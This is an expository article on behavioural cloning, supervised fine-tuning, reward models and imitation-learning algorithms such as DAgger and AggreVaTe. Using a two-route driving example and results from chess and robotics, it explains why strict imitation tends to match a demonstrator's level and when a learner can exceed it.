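# Behavioural cloning and reward-model-guided reinforcement learning: why strict imitation can lock in suboptimal demonstrations

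## Learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards

Behavioural cloning trains a computer system to act by copying recorded behaviour. Engineers record what a person or another system did in each situation, then fit a model that predicts the recorded action from the situation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For many tasks nobody can write down the scoring rule, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to human judgements and use its output as the score.

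Most chatbots learn from both demonstrations and rewards. Developers usually train a language model to imitate chosen example answers first, then train it further against a reward model or some other score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One common argument for the second stage is that a model trained only to imitate copies the faults in its examples, whereas learning from scores can remove those faults and perhaps lead to behaviour that none of the examples contained. Testing this argument requires some definitions and notation.

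### Policies, trajectories and returns

A state $s$ is the situation a system faces at one moment, and an action $a$ is what it does in that state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Lambert's smallest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Tossing a coin is also a policy, but it keeps the room less comfortable.

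A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of states and actions, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Its return is the total true reward along the way:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

"True" here means the reward that the people running the system actually care about, whether or not the learning algorithm has access to it. Since both the policy and the world can involve chance, the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. The probability of a particular one is a product:

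$$P_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1} P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h).$$

The factor $\rho$ describes where the run starts, and the factors $P$ describe how the world responds. Training changes only the factors $\pi$. A policy's quality is its average return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$. Textbooks often use a discount factor to reduce the weight of later rewards. Lambert notes that work on language models usually sets this factor to 1, which removes the discount. The definition of $J(\pi)$ here also omits it.

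### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning starts from $N$ trajectories recorded from a demonstrator, a person or system with policy $\pi_D$. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", which suggests more skill than the mathematics needs. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical study of how much data cloning requires, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress that the expert can be any policy, optimal or not. A demonstration is suboptimal if its return is lower than some achievable policy would get. The trajectories contain states and actions but no rewards, so suboptimal demonstrations are not labelled as such.

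The algorithm then looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Formally, it minimises

$$L_{BC}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i),$$

where $i$ counts demonstrations. The result is the clone, $\pi_{BC}$. A policy that gives a recorded action probability 0.9 pays about 0.11 for that step (with natural logarithms). At probability 0.1 it pays about 2.3, and as the probability approaches zero the cost grows without limit. The reward $r$ appears nowhere in the formula. A blunder and a brilliant move by the demonstrator enter the sum in exactly the same way.

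Foster and colleagues also give an older version of the loss, which counts the steps where the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's. That version suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. The logarithmic version is the one widely used in practice, and it also handles a demonstrator whose actions in the same state vary.

The standard early example of behavioural cloning is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, and hoped to have the network learn from a human driver next. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how he did this. A person drove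 the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes, while the network received a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as its target. The target was encoded as a bell-shaped hill of activation around that direction, which Pomerleau compared to a probability density, so the loss was similar but not identical to the one above. Afterwards the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

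Pomerleau faced two problems with learning from a human driver. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to return to it, so Pomerleau used software to make 14 sideways-shifted copies of each image and corrected the steering target for each copy. The driver also sometimes steered wrongly, and these mistakes entered the set of 200 training examples. Pomerleau worried that they would accumulate, because on each cycle he discarded the ten examples that the network already predicted best. He therefore discarded five more at random. Prediction error alone was a poor guide to which examples to remove, because a large error could come from either a driver's mistake or an awkward bend.

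### The same loss on tokens

For language models, behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) treat the next token as the action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. Taking an action only appends that token to the state. A trajectory is a prompt with a finished answer, and $H$ is the maximum length.

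The SFT loss for a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h).$$

If the model gives the three tokens of a demonstrated answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.1. This demonstration's share of $L_{BC}$ is then about 2.30, which is both the negative logarithm of 0.1 and the sum of the three token losses, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39.

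Lambert adds that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of web text. The data are different, and prompt tokens do not count towards the loss. This exclusion fits the view of SFT as behavioural cloning, because the prompt is a state the model responds to and contains no action to copy.

SFT often has no single, obvious demonstrator. The demonstrations may come from many paid writers, so that $\pi_D$ is a mixture of all their habits, or from another model. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, whose roughly one million fine-tuning examples came mostly from other language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, also compare SFT to behavioural cloning and say that SFT depends heavily on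 the quality of its demonstrations.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a learned function that scores states or trajectories as a substitute for the true reward. We write $\hat r(\tau)$ for its score of a trajectory $\tau$. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either a numerical score.

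*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward model learned from human comparisons could train fairly complex behaviour in simulated robots and Atari games. While the policy acted, people watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. At the same time, the reward model adjusted its scores to fit their choices, which changed the rewards the policy trained on. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Part of the motivation was that a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but about an hour of comparisons was enough to train the robot to do one.

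The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat r(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_1) - \hat r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero and means little by itself.

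Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise $-\log \sigma(\hat r(\tau^+) - \hat r(\tau^-))$ over all recorded comparisons, where $\tau^+$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau^-$ the other. Like the cloning loss, this is a negative log-probability, but of a judge's preferences rather than a demonstrator's actions. Lambert explains that for language models, the reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its representation of the whole answer into one number.

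The formula implies that judges stop making mistakes when the gap between scores is large enough, but real people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random response, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale of scores. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is unreasonable when the data pool many judges who disagree, though they, like nearly everyone, still use the formula for most of their analysis.

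Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour instead of comparisons. It assumes that what people do reveals something about what they want.

### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to achieve a high average score. The algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy, scores them, makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats. The average score is $J(\pi)$ when the true reward is used. Training with a reward model instead maximises the average of $\hat r(\tau)$, in the hope that $J(\pi)$ rises too. Jiang and colleagues compare the two training objectives for language models. SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ from the data set, while reinforcement learning maximises the average of $r(x, y)$ over answers $y$ from the policy.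 In reinforcement learning, the policy therefore generates its own training examples, and the score determines how each one changes the policy. A variant called offline reinforcement learning uses no fresh samples and aims to learn a better policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories with rewards.

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. Raising the reward model's score past the point where the true return begins to fall is called over-optimisation, and the usual guard against it is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$. For language models $\pi_{ref}$ is typically the model as SFT left it. The objective becomes

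$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{ref}}(\tau)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy hardly ever did. If the reference policy gives some behaviour probability zero, any use of that behaviour makes the penalty infinite. The smaller the number $\beta$, the weaker the penalty and the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score.

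### Where the score comes from

Scores can come from a learned reward model or from other sources, such as a verifier, which is a fixed check that isn't trained. A claim about "training with rewards" may not hold for every source. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. In another, the model is asked to write a Fibonacci function, and a program runs the code on three test inputs. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A verifier does not pick up the quirks of human judges, but it can be incomplete. For example, code that returned the right values for those three inputs and wrong values for all others would pass.

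In a game, the rules determine the reward, such as the score in Atari or the result in chess, and the designer of the learning system does not choose it. Games are popular for experiments partly because this lets researchers hide the score during training and still use it to measure $J(\pi)$ afterwards. Christiano and colleagues trained a policy from comparisons alone and used the game's score to measure how well it had learned.

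Some authors, including Swamy and colleagues, also call a learned reward model a verifier. The difference between a learned model and a fixed check matters when discussing errors, so "verifier" is best kept for the fixed check.

### A choice between two routes

A very small example makes most of these ideas calculable. A driver has to get from a depot to a shop and makes a single choice, so $H = 1$. The slow route has a return of 4 and the quick route has a return of 10. The demonstrator takes the slow route 80% of the time, perhaps out of habit, and the quick route 20% of the time. The demonstrator's average return is

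$$J(\pi_D) = 0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.2.$$

The best possible policy always takes the quick route and averages 10. Among $N = 100$ recorded trips, we would expect about 80 suboptimal demonstrations and 20 optimal ones. The data therefore include the best behaviour, even though the demonstrator is mediocre on average.

If a reward model scores the two routes by their true returns, the gap is 6, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge prefers the quick route 99.8% of the time. Real judges are less consistent. If they preferred the quick route in three comparisons out of four, the fitted gap would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The reward model would then rank the routes correctly but understate the difference in their true returns. The KL penalty for a policy that always takes the quick route depends on its divergence from the demonstrator, which is $\ln(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6.

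The example has only one step, so an early mistake cannot lead to unfamiliar states later, the way it could for ALVINN. It also has no route better than the quick one, and showing behaviour that nobody demonstrated would require a third route.

### The argument in four claims

The case for reward models over strict imitation runs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Cloning aims at the demonstrator's behaviour, not at the best behaviour.
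2. Cloning can remove better alternatives from the policy.
3. A reward model can rank trajectories, including ones better than any demonstrated.
4. Training against the reward model reaches those better trajectories.

Lock-in happens when a cloned policy stays at low-quality behaviour from its data, and it can be more or less serious. Suppose a demonstrator takes the quick route 20% of the time. If the clone also takes it 20% of the time, its training does nothing to increase that rate. A clone that never takes the quick route is more seriously stuck, because sampling from it will never produce the better alternative. The probability a policy gives to good actions or outputs is called its coverage. The demonstrator's coverage of the quick route is 0.2, and the second clone's is zero.

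Coverage also matters when learning from rewards. A reward model may rank the quick route first, but an algorithm that learns by scoring the policy's own attempts can reinforce that route only if the policy sometimes tries it. If cloning has already removed the route from the policy's behaviour, training may never reinforce it, even if the reward model ranks it correctly.

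## Why cloning aims at the demonstrator's performance, and when it exceeds it

A cloned policy can fall short of the best achievable policy because the demonstrator fell short of it, because the clone copies the demonstrator imperfectly, or both. If $\pi^*$ is the best achievable policy, the whole shortfall is a sum of two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{BC}) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D)\big] + \big[J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_{BC})\big].$$

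The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall and the second is the copying error. For the driver who takes the quick route 20% of the time, the shortfall is 10 − 5.2 = 4.8, however many trips we record. The copying error depends on how closely the clone matches the 20%. In a sample of 100 trips, the share of quick trips typically differs from 20% by about 4 percentage points, which changes the clone's return by about 0.24 in either direction. With 10,000 trips, these figures fall to 0.4 points and about 0.024. More data therefore brings the clone's return closer to the driver's average of 5.2.

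Most theory about cloning concerns only the copying error. This is easy to overlook because many papers write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator and use "suboptimality" to mean the shortfall from the demonstrator's return. A clone with zero suboptimality in that sense can still be a poor policy if the demonstrator performs poorly.

### Why good and bad actions count equally

The gradient of the cloning loss shows why training leaves the first bracket alone. Suppose the policy computes a number $z_a$ for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. If the demonstrator took action $d$ in state $s$, then

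$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\big[-\log \pi(d \mid s)\big] = \pi(a \mid s) - \mathbb{1}[a = d],$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for all others. Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises $z_d$ in proportion to $1 - \pi(d \mid s)$ and lowers the rest. The size of this push depends on how improbable the demonstrated action was under the current policy. The return doesn't appear. If a blunder has probability 0.01 under the policy, the push towards it is 0.99, whereas a good move that already has probability 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. Per example, a surprising mistake can therefore change the policy more than a familiar good action.

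Averaged over the driver's trips, the derivative for the quick route is $\pi(\text{quick}) - 0.2$, which is zero only when the policy takes the quick route 20% of the time. A policy that starts by choosing each route half the time has an average return of 7. Cloning this driver lowers its share of quick trips from 50% to 20%, and its return from 7 to 5.2, the same as the driver's. So cloning can worsen a policy that starts out better than the demonstrator.

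### How copying errors compound

The copying error can be much larger than the clone's rate of mistakes suggests. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on it grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound is then

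$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_{BC}) \le H^2 \epsilon.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give an informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The clone makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case it never recovers and gets no reward from then on, a loss of $H - t + 1$. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most $H^2\epsilon$, and never more than $H$. With a mistake rate of 1%, the worst-case expected loss is about 0.53 out of 10 on a ten-step task and about 37 out of 100 on a hundred-step task, so ten times as many steps lead to about seventy times the loss. If each mistake lost only the reward of its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 1.

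The clone trains on states the demonstrator reached but has to act in states it reaches itself. After one mistake, it may be in a state the demonstrator never reached, where it has little relevant training and is more likely to make further mistakes. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images were an early remedy for this problem.

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the mistake rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how much data it takes to make the copying error small, in a setting with $S$ possible states. In outline, their argument for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state goes as follows. The clone copies correctly wherever the recordings show what the demonstrator did, so it goes wrong only in states that are missing from them. If the demonstrator reaches some state at a given step with probability $p$, then the chance of reaching it on a new run and finding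 it missing from all $N$ recordings is $p(1-p)^N$, which never exceeds about $0.37/N$. Adding this up over $S$ states and $H$ steps gives a chance of order $HS/N$ of meeting an unfamiliar state at all. Each such event can cost the rest of the run, up to $H$, so the expected copying error is of order

$$\frac{H^2 S}{N}.$$

For demonstrators who act partly at random, the result has an extra factor of $\log N$. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any learning method, there is some task and demonstrator for which the expected copying error is at least of order $H^2 S/N$, so no other method has a better worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The best-known example of quadratic growth from Ross and Bagnell's work is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns a policy that errs at a fixed rate, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning from a single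 recorded trajectory makes no error on that example.

None of this requires a good demonstrator. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) restate the two bounds for a demonstrator who may be random and suboptimal. They conclude that without reward information, one cannot in general get a better policy from the demonstrations than the plain clone. This is a worst-case result over tasks and demonstrators, so a method could still do better when the demonstrator's mistakes have a helpful pattern.

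### When the length of the task stops mattering

A squared dependence on $H$ looks alarming for language models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. Foster and colleagues found that it isn't inherent to cloning. Suppose that the total return of a trajectory always lies between 0 and $R_{max}$, that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and that the clone comes from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. Then, up to a constant, the copying error with high probability is at most

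$$R_{max}\,\frac{\log |\Pi|}{N}.$$

The number of steps, $H$, does not appear explicitly, but either factor can depend on it. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R_{max} = H$ and the error grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the whole run earns a single reward of 1 for success, as when a program checks a final answer, then $R_{max} = 1$. The term $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much there is to learn. It need not grow with $H$ when one network handles all steps. When the clone has a separate table of actions for each step, as in the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, it grows in proportion to $H$. If $R_{max} = H$ as well, the error again grows with $H^2$.

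A rough calculation shows how this fits with Ross and Bagnell's bound. $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps contain $NH$ recorded actions. If all of them help to train the same network, the mistake rate per step falls roughly as $1/(NH)$, and $H^2\epsilon$ becomes $H/N$. Longer demonstrations give the clone more opportunities to go wrong, and errors still compound at a fixed mistake rate, but the extra examples lower that rate.

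The result has conditions that real data may not meet. If the demonstrator relied on something the clone cannot observe, no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, and more data will not drive the error to zero. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error bound generally shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is why 100 times as many recorded trips made the driver's clone only ten times as accurate. At any rate of convergence, the clone's performance approaches $J(\pi_D)$ as the copying error vanishes.

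### Asking the demonstrator for more labels

When a clone ends up in states the demonstrator never visited, an obvious response is to ask the demonstrator what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). DAgger starts with an ordinary clone. The clone performs the task, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the old data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. DAgger was first used in video games. A human supplied the labels in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied them in Super Mario Bros.

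DAgger's guarantee depends on how much return a single mistake can lose. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ now be the mistake rate that the best available policy achieves on all the states collected during training. After enough rounds, the algorithm finds a policy whose return is at most about $uH\epsilon$ below the demonstrator's, plus a constant. A driver who drifts towards the verge can usually steer back within a few steps, so $u$ is small and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the trip. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound again grows with $H^2$. This explains how DAgger can work well in practice even though Rajaraman and colleagues proved that it cannot beat cloning in the worst case. Their lower bound holds even when the learner can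 query the demonstrator during training, because recovery is impossible in the task they built.

An identity in the proof by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell makes clear why DAgger doesn't raise the demonstrator's level. Let $Q_D(s, a)$ be the average return from state $s$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ and the demonstrator does everything after that. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_D) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi}\big[\,Q_D(s_h, \pi) - Q_D(s_h, \pi_D)\,\big],$$

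where $Q_D(s, \pi)$ averages over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. Each term compares the learner's choice with the demonstrator's in a state the learner actually reached. DAgger trains the learner to agree with the demonstrator in those states, and perfect agreement makes every term zero. To beat the demonstrator, the learner has to disagree in states where another action is better, and DAgger's labels give no sign of where those are. If we kept asking the driver at the depot which way to go, we would keep getting "slow" four times out of five. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise describes the outcome as a policy that agrees better with the expert across the full range of states it encounters.

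### Learning what actions cost

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, pointed out a further problem with counting disagreements. DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. A learner being trained to drive along the edge of a cliff could therefore drive off immediately and still agree very closely with the expert for the rest of the run. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's choice is to go straight on, which is very easy to imitate.

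In each practice run of their algorithm, AggreVaTe, the current policy acts up to a randomly chosen moment, tries an action, and hands control to the demonstrator for the rest of the run. The algorithm records the total cost from that moment on as a training example for that action. The next policy learns to choose actions with a low recorded cost in states that the learner itself reaches. In terms of returns, these are actions with a high $Q_D$.

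This is enough to beat the driver in the two-route example. The quick route has $Q_D = 10$, the slow route has 4, and the driver's average is 5.2. A policy trained on these numbers always takes the quick route, and the identity gives an improvement of 10 − 5.2 = 4.8, which is the driver's entire shortfall. Ross and Bagnell guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, provided that some available policy chooses actions with close to the highest $Q_D$. Their method still allows the learner to do better.

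AggreVaTe can mislead the learner because it calculates costs as if the demonstrator will take over. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs instead of a longer, safe road to the same goal. The recorded costs favour the narrow road because the expert drives it without trouble. Even if no policy available to the learner can stay on that road, the learner takes it and eventually falls off. A weak demonstrator can instead make the learner avoid a route that it could drive well. Suppose the quick route had a second junction, where the driver always turned the wrong way and got a return of 2. AggreVaTe would then prefer the slow route, with its return of 4, although a learner that turned correctly at the second junction would get 10.

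LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), from *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015), reduces this dependence by finishing some practice runs with the demonstrator and others with the learner's own current policy. In experiments on language-processing tasks, such as labelling words with their parts of speech, finishing every run with the demonstrator worked well when the demonstrator was optimal, but the mixture did substantially better when the demonstrator was suboptimal or bad. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the idea to language models. Instead of mixing the two kinds of run, its method trains in the style of AggreVaTe for a set number of iterations, then switches to a variant of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

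AggreVaTe and LOLS fall between imitation and reinforcement learning. They use a demonstrator, but they also require a measure of how well each practice run went, which the cloning loss leaves out. Their success supports the view that strict cloning aims at the demonstrator's level, since exceeding that level required this measure.

### When a clone beats everyone it copied

Clones sometimes outperform their demonstrators without seeing any reward, which is a serious objection to the argument above. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how clones do this, using theorems and chess experiments.

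The paper's first result is consistent with the argument so far. Suppose $k$ demonstrators each label situations from the same source, and the clone has unlimited data and fits it exactly. The clone's policy is then the average of the $k$ policies. Average reward is linear in the policy, so the clone's average reward is the mean of the demonstrators' average rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator.

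Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a trained model's choices less random, can let a clone outperform its demonstrators. Usually, a temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the policy is unchanged, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it approaches always taking the most probable action. If the policy is an average over many demonstrators, the most probable action is the one with the most support among them, so sampling at low temperature amounts to taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone beats its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the policy that always takes the most probable action does.

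Two of their cases show when the vote works. In one, a single demonstrator knows the best action but acts at random some of the time. If there are ten possible actions and the demonstrator acts at random 90% of the time, the best action has probability 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, while each of the others has 0.09. Always choosing the most probable action therefore gives perfect play. In the other case, each demonstrator is perfect in one region and random everywhere else. With five demonstrators and ten actions, the best action in any region has probability 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, while each of the others has 0.08, so the clone becomes an expert in every region.

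Both cases assume that mistakes scatter over many different actions while correct choices are concentrated on one. The two-route driver, however, usually makes the same mistake. An exact clone of him averages 5.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the clone takes the slow route 94% of the time and averages about 4.35. At a temperature near zero, it always takes the slow route and gets 4. If we reverse the proportions, so that the driver takes the quick route 80% of the time, he averages 8.8 and a clone at a temperature near zero gets 10. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only where the most common action is the right one, and we can't tell from the demonstrations whether it is.

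Zhang and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The full database held about a billion games from January to October 2023. Each model learned to predict the next character of a written game record. Its input included no board, player ratings or rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The researchers measured each model's rating over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

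At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The rating scale is uncertain by roughly 50 points because Stockfish's rating at each level was an estimate, but the model capped at 1000 gained more than 400 points.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised how often its move matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions the gain exceeded 5 points. So the vote seems to matter mostly in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

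The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity, and that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, whereas a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. They tested this on positions that occurred more than 100 times and found that players' moves varied less as the cap rose, which fits their explanation. But this is a correlation across three data sets, and it covers mainly openings and endgames, because almost every position after about move 16 occurs only once. A literal vote is impossible in those unique positions, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, which the theory doesn't cover. A separate simulation gave more direct support. Five artificial demonstrators labelled points with differently distorted versions of the correct rule, and the clone beat the best of them when the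 distortions were large and the temperature was low.

The chess result is an exception to the claim that a clone can't exceed its demonstrators. Cloning still trains the model to match their average, but the model exceeds them because of a change made after training and a favourable pattern of errors. The result doesn't contradict the worst-case result that Wagenmaker and colleagues restate, because the vote wouldn't correct a demonstrator's consistent bad habits. Zhang and colleagues say that their findings concern the removal of errors, and they give no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

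### Cloning selected demonstrations

A clone can also beat its demonstrator by copying only part of what the demonstrator did. If we rank the driver's 100 trips by return and keep the best 20, all of them took the quick route, and the clone gets 10. If we keep the best 50, 20 are quick and 30 are slow, and the clone gets 6.4. The training algorithm is still plain behavioural cloning, and the clone still imitates the demonstrator in its data. But the selected trips are equivalent to data from a better demonstrator, one who takes the quick route 100% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

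A return-conditioned policy learns from all the data. It learns $\pi(a \mid s, R)$, the probability of each action given the state and the trajectory's return. When using the policy, the engineer sets $R$ to a high value. All of the driver's trips with a return of 10 took the quick route, so setting $R = 10$ produces the quick route every time.

Both methods can copy an action that did well only by luck. Suppose the driver also took a ferry on 10 of 100 trips, and the ferry has a return of 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Its average return is 2, the worst of the three options, but the best trip in the data is probably a ferry trip. A policy cloned from that trip would always take the ferry, and so would a return-conditioned policy with $R$ set to 20. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this error by estimating each action's average return.

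Selection needs some judgement of quality, but this doesn't have to be a numerical return. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting with a small set of expert demonstrations, a large set of mixed quality, and no rewards. The general approach multiplies each term of the cloning loss by a weight $f(s, a)$ between 0 and 1, so that poor actions count for less. Several earlier methods gave high weight to actions that resembled the expert's. Yue and colleagues instead select actions that lead back to states the experts visited, even if no expert took those actions. Their method outperformed earlier ones on 20 of 21 benchmarks. The judgement of quality here comes from whoever labelled the small data set "expert". Yue and colleagues mention one earlier method that weighted the data by the predictions of previously trained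 clones. It works only if most of the data come from experts, the same condition that limits the vote in chess.

The judgement can also come from the clone's own attempts. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, present Demo-SCORE, a method for robots. They first train a policy on all demonstrations, let it attempt the task at several points during training, and record whether each attempt succeeds. They then train a small neural network to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed. To stop this classifier from fitting the quirks of one set of attempts, they choose the version that predicts best on attempts from a later stage of training. They use it to score every demonstration, discard those scoring below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

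In two simulated tasks, a two-armed robot inserting a peg into a socket and a one-armed robot placing a square nut on a peg, this raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points over cloning all the data. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as picking a strawberry from a crowded plate, the gains were 15 to 40 points, though with only 30 trials per policy. The square-nut task allows a comparison of several ways to use the same attempts. These are average success rates in per cent, by the number of attempts recorded at each checkpoint (a saved stage of training):

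| Method | Basis for preferring some data | 100 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all demonstrations | None | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Weighting by training loss | How well the policy predicts the actions | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Return-conditioned policy | Success or failure, as an extra input | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| Adding successful attempts to the data | Success or failure | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Demo-SCORE | Classifier trained on success or failure | 94.4 | 92.0 |

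On this task, every method that used success labels beat plain cloning, but the method that relied on prediction error did not. Weighting by training loss did help on the peg-and-socket task, so prediction error can help, but it is unreliable, as Pomerleau had already found with ALVINN.

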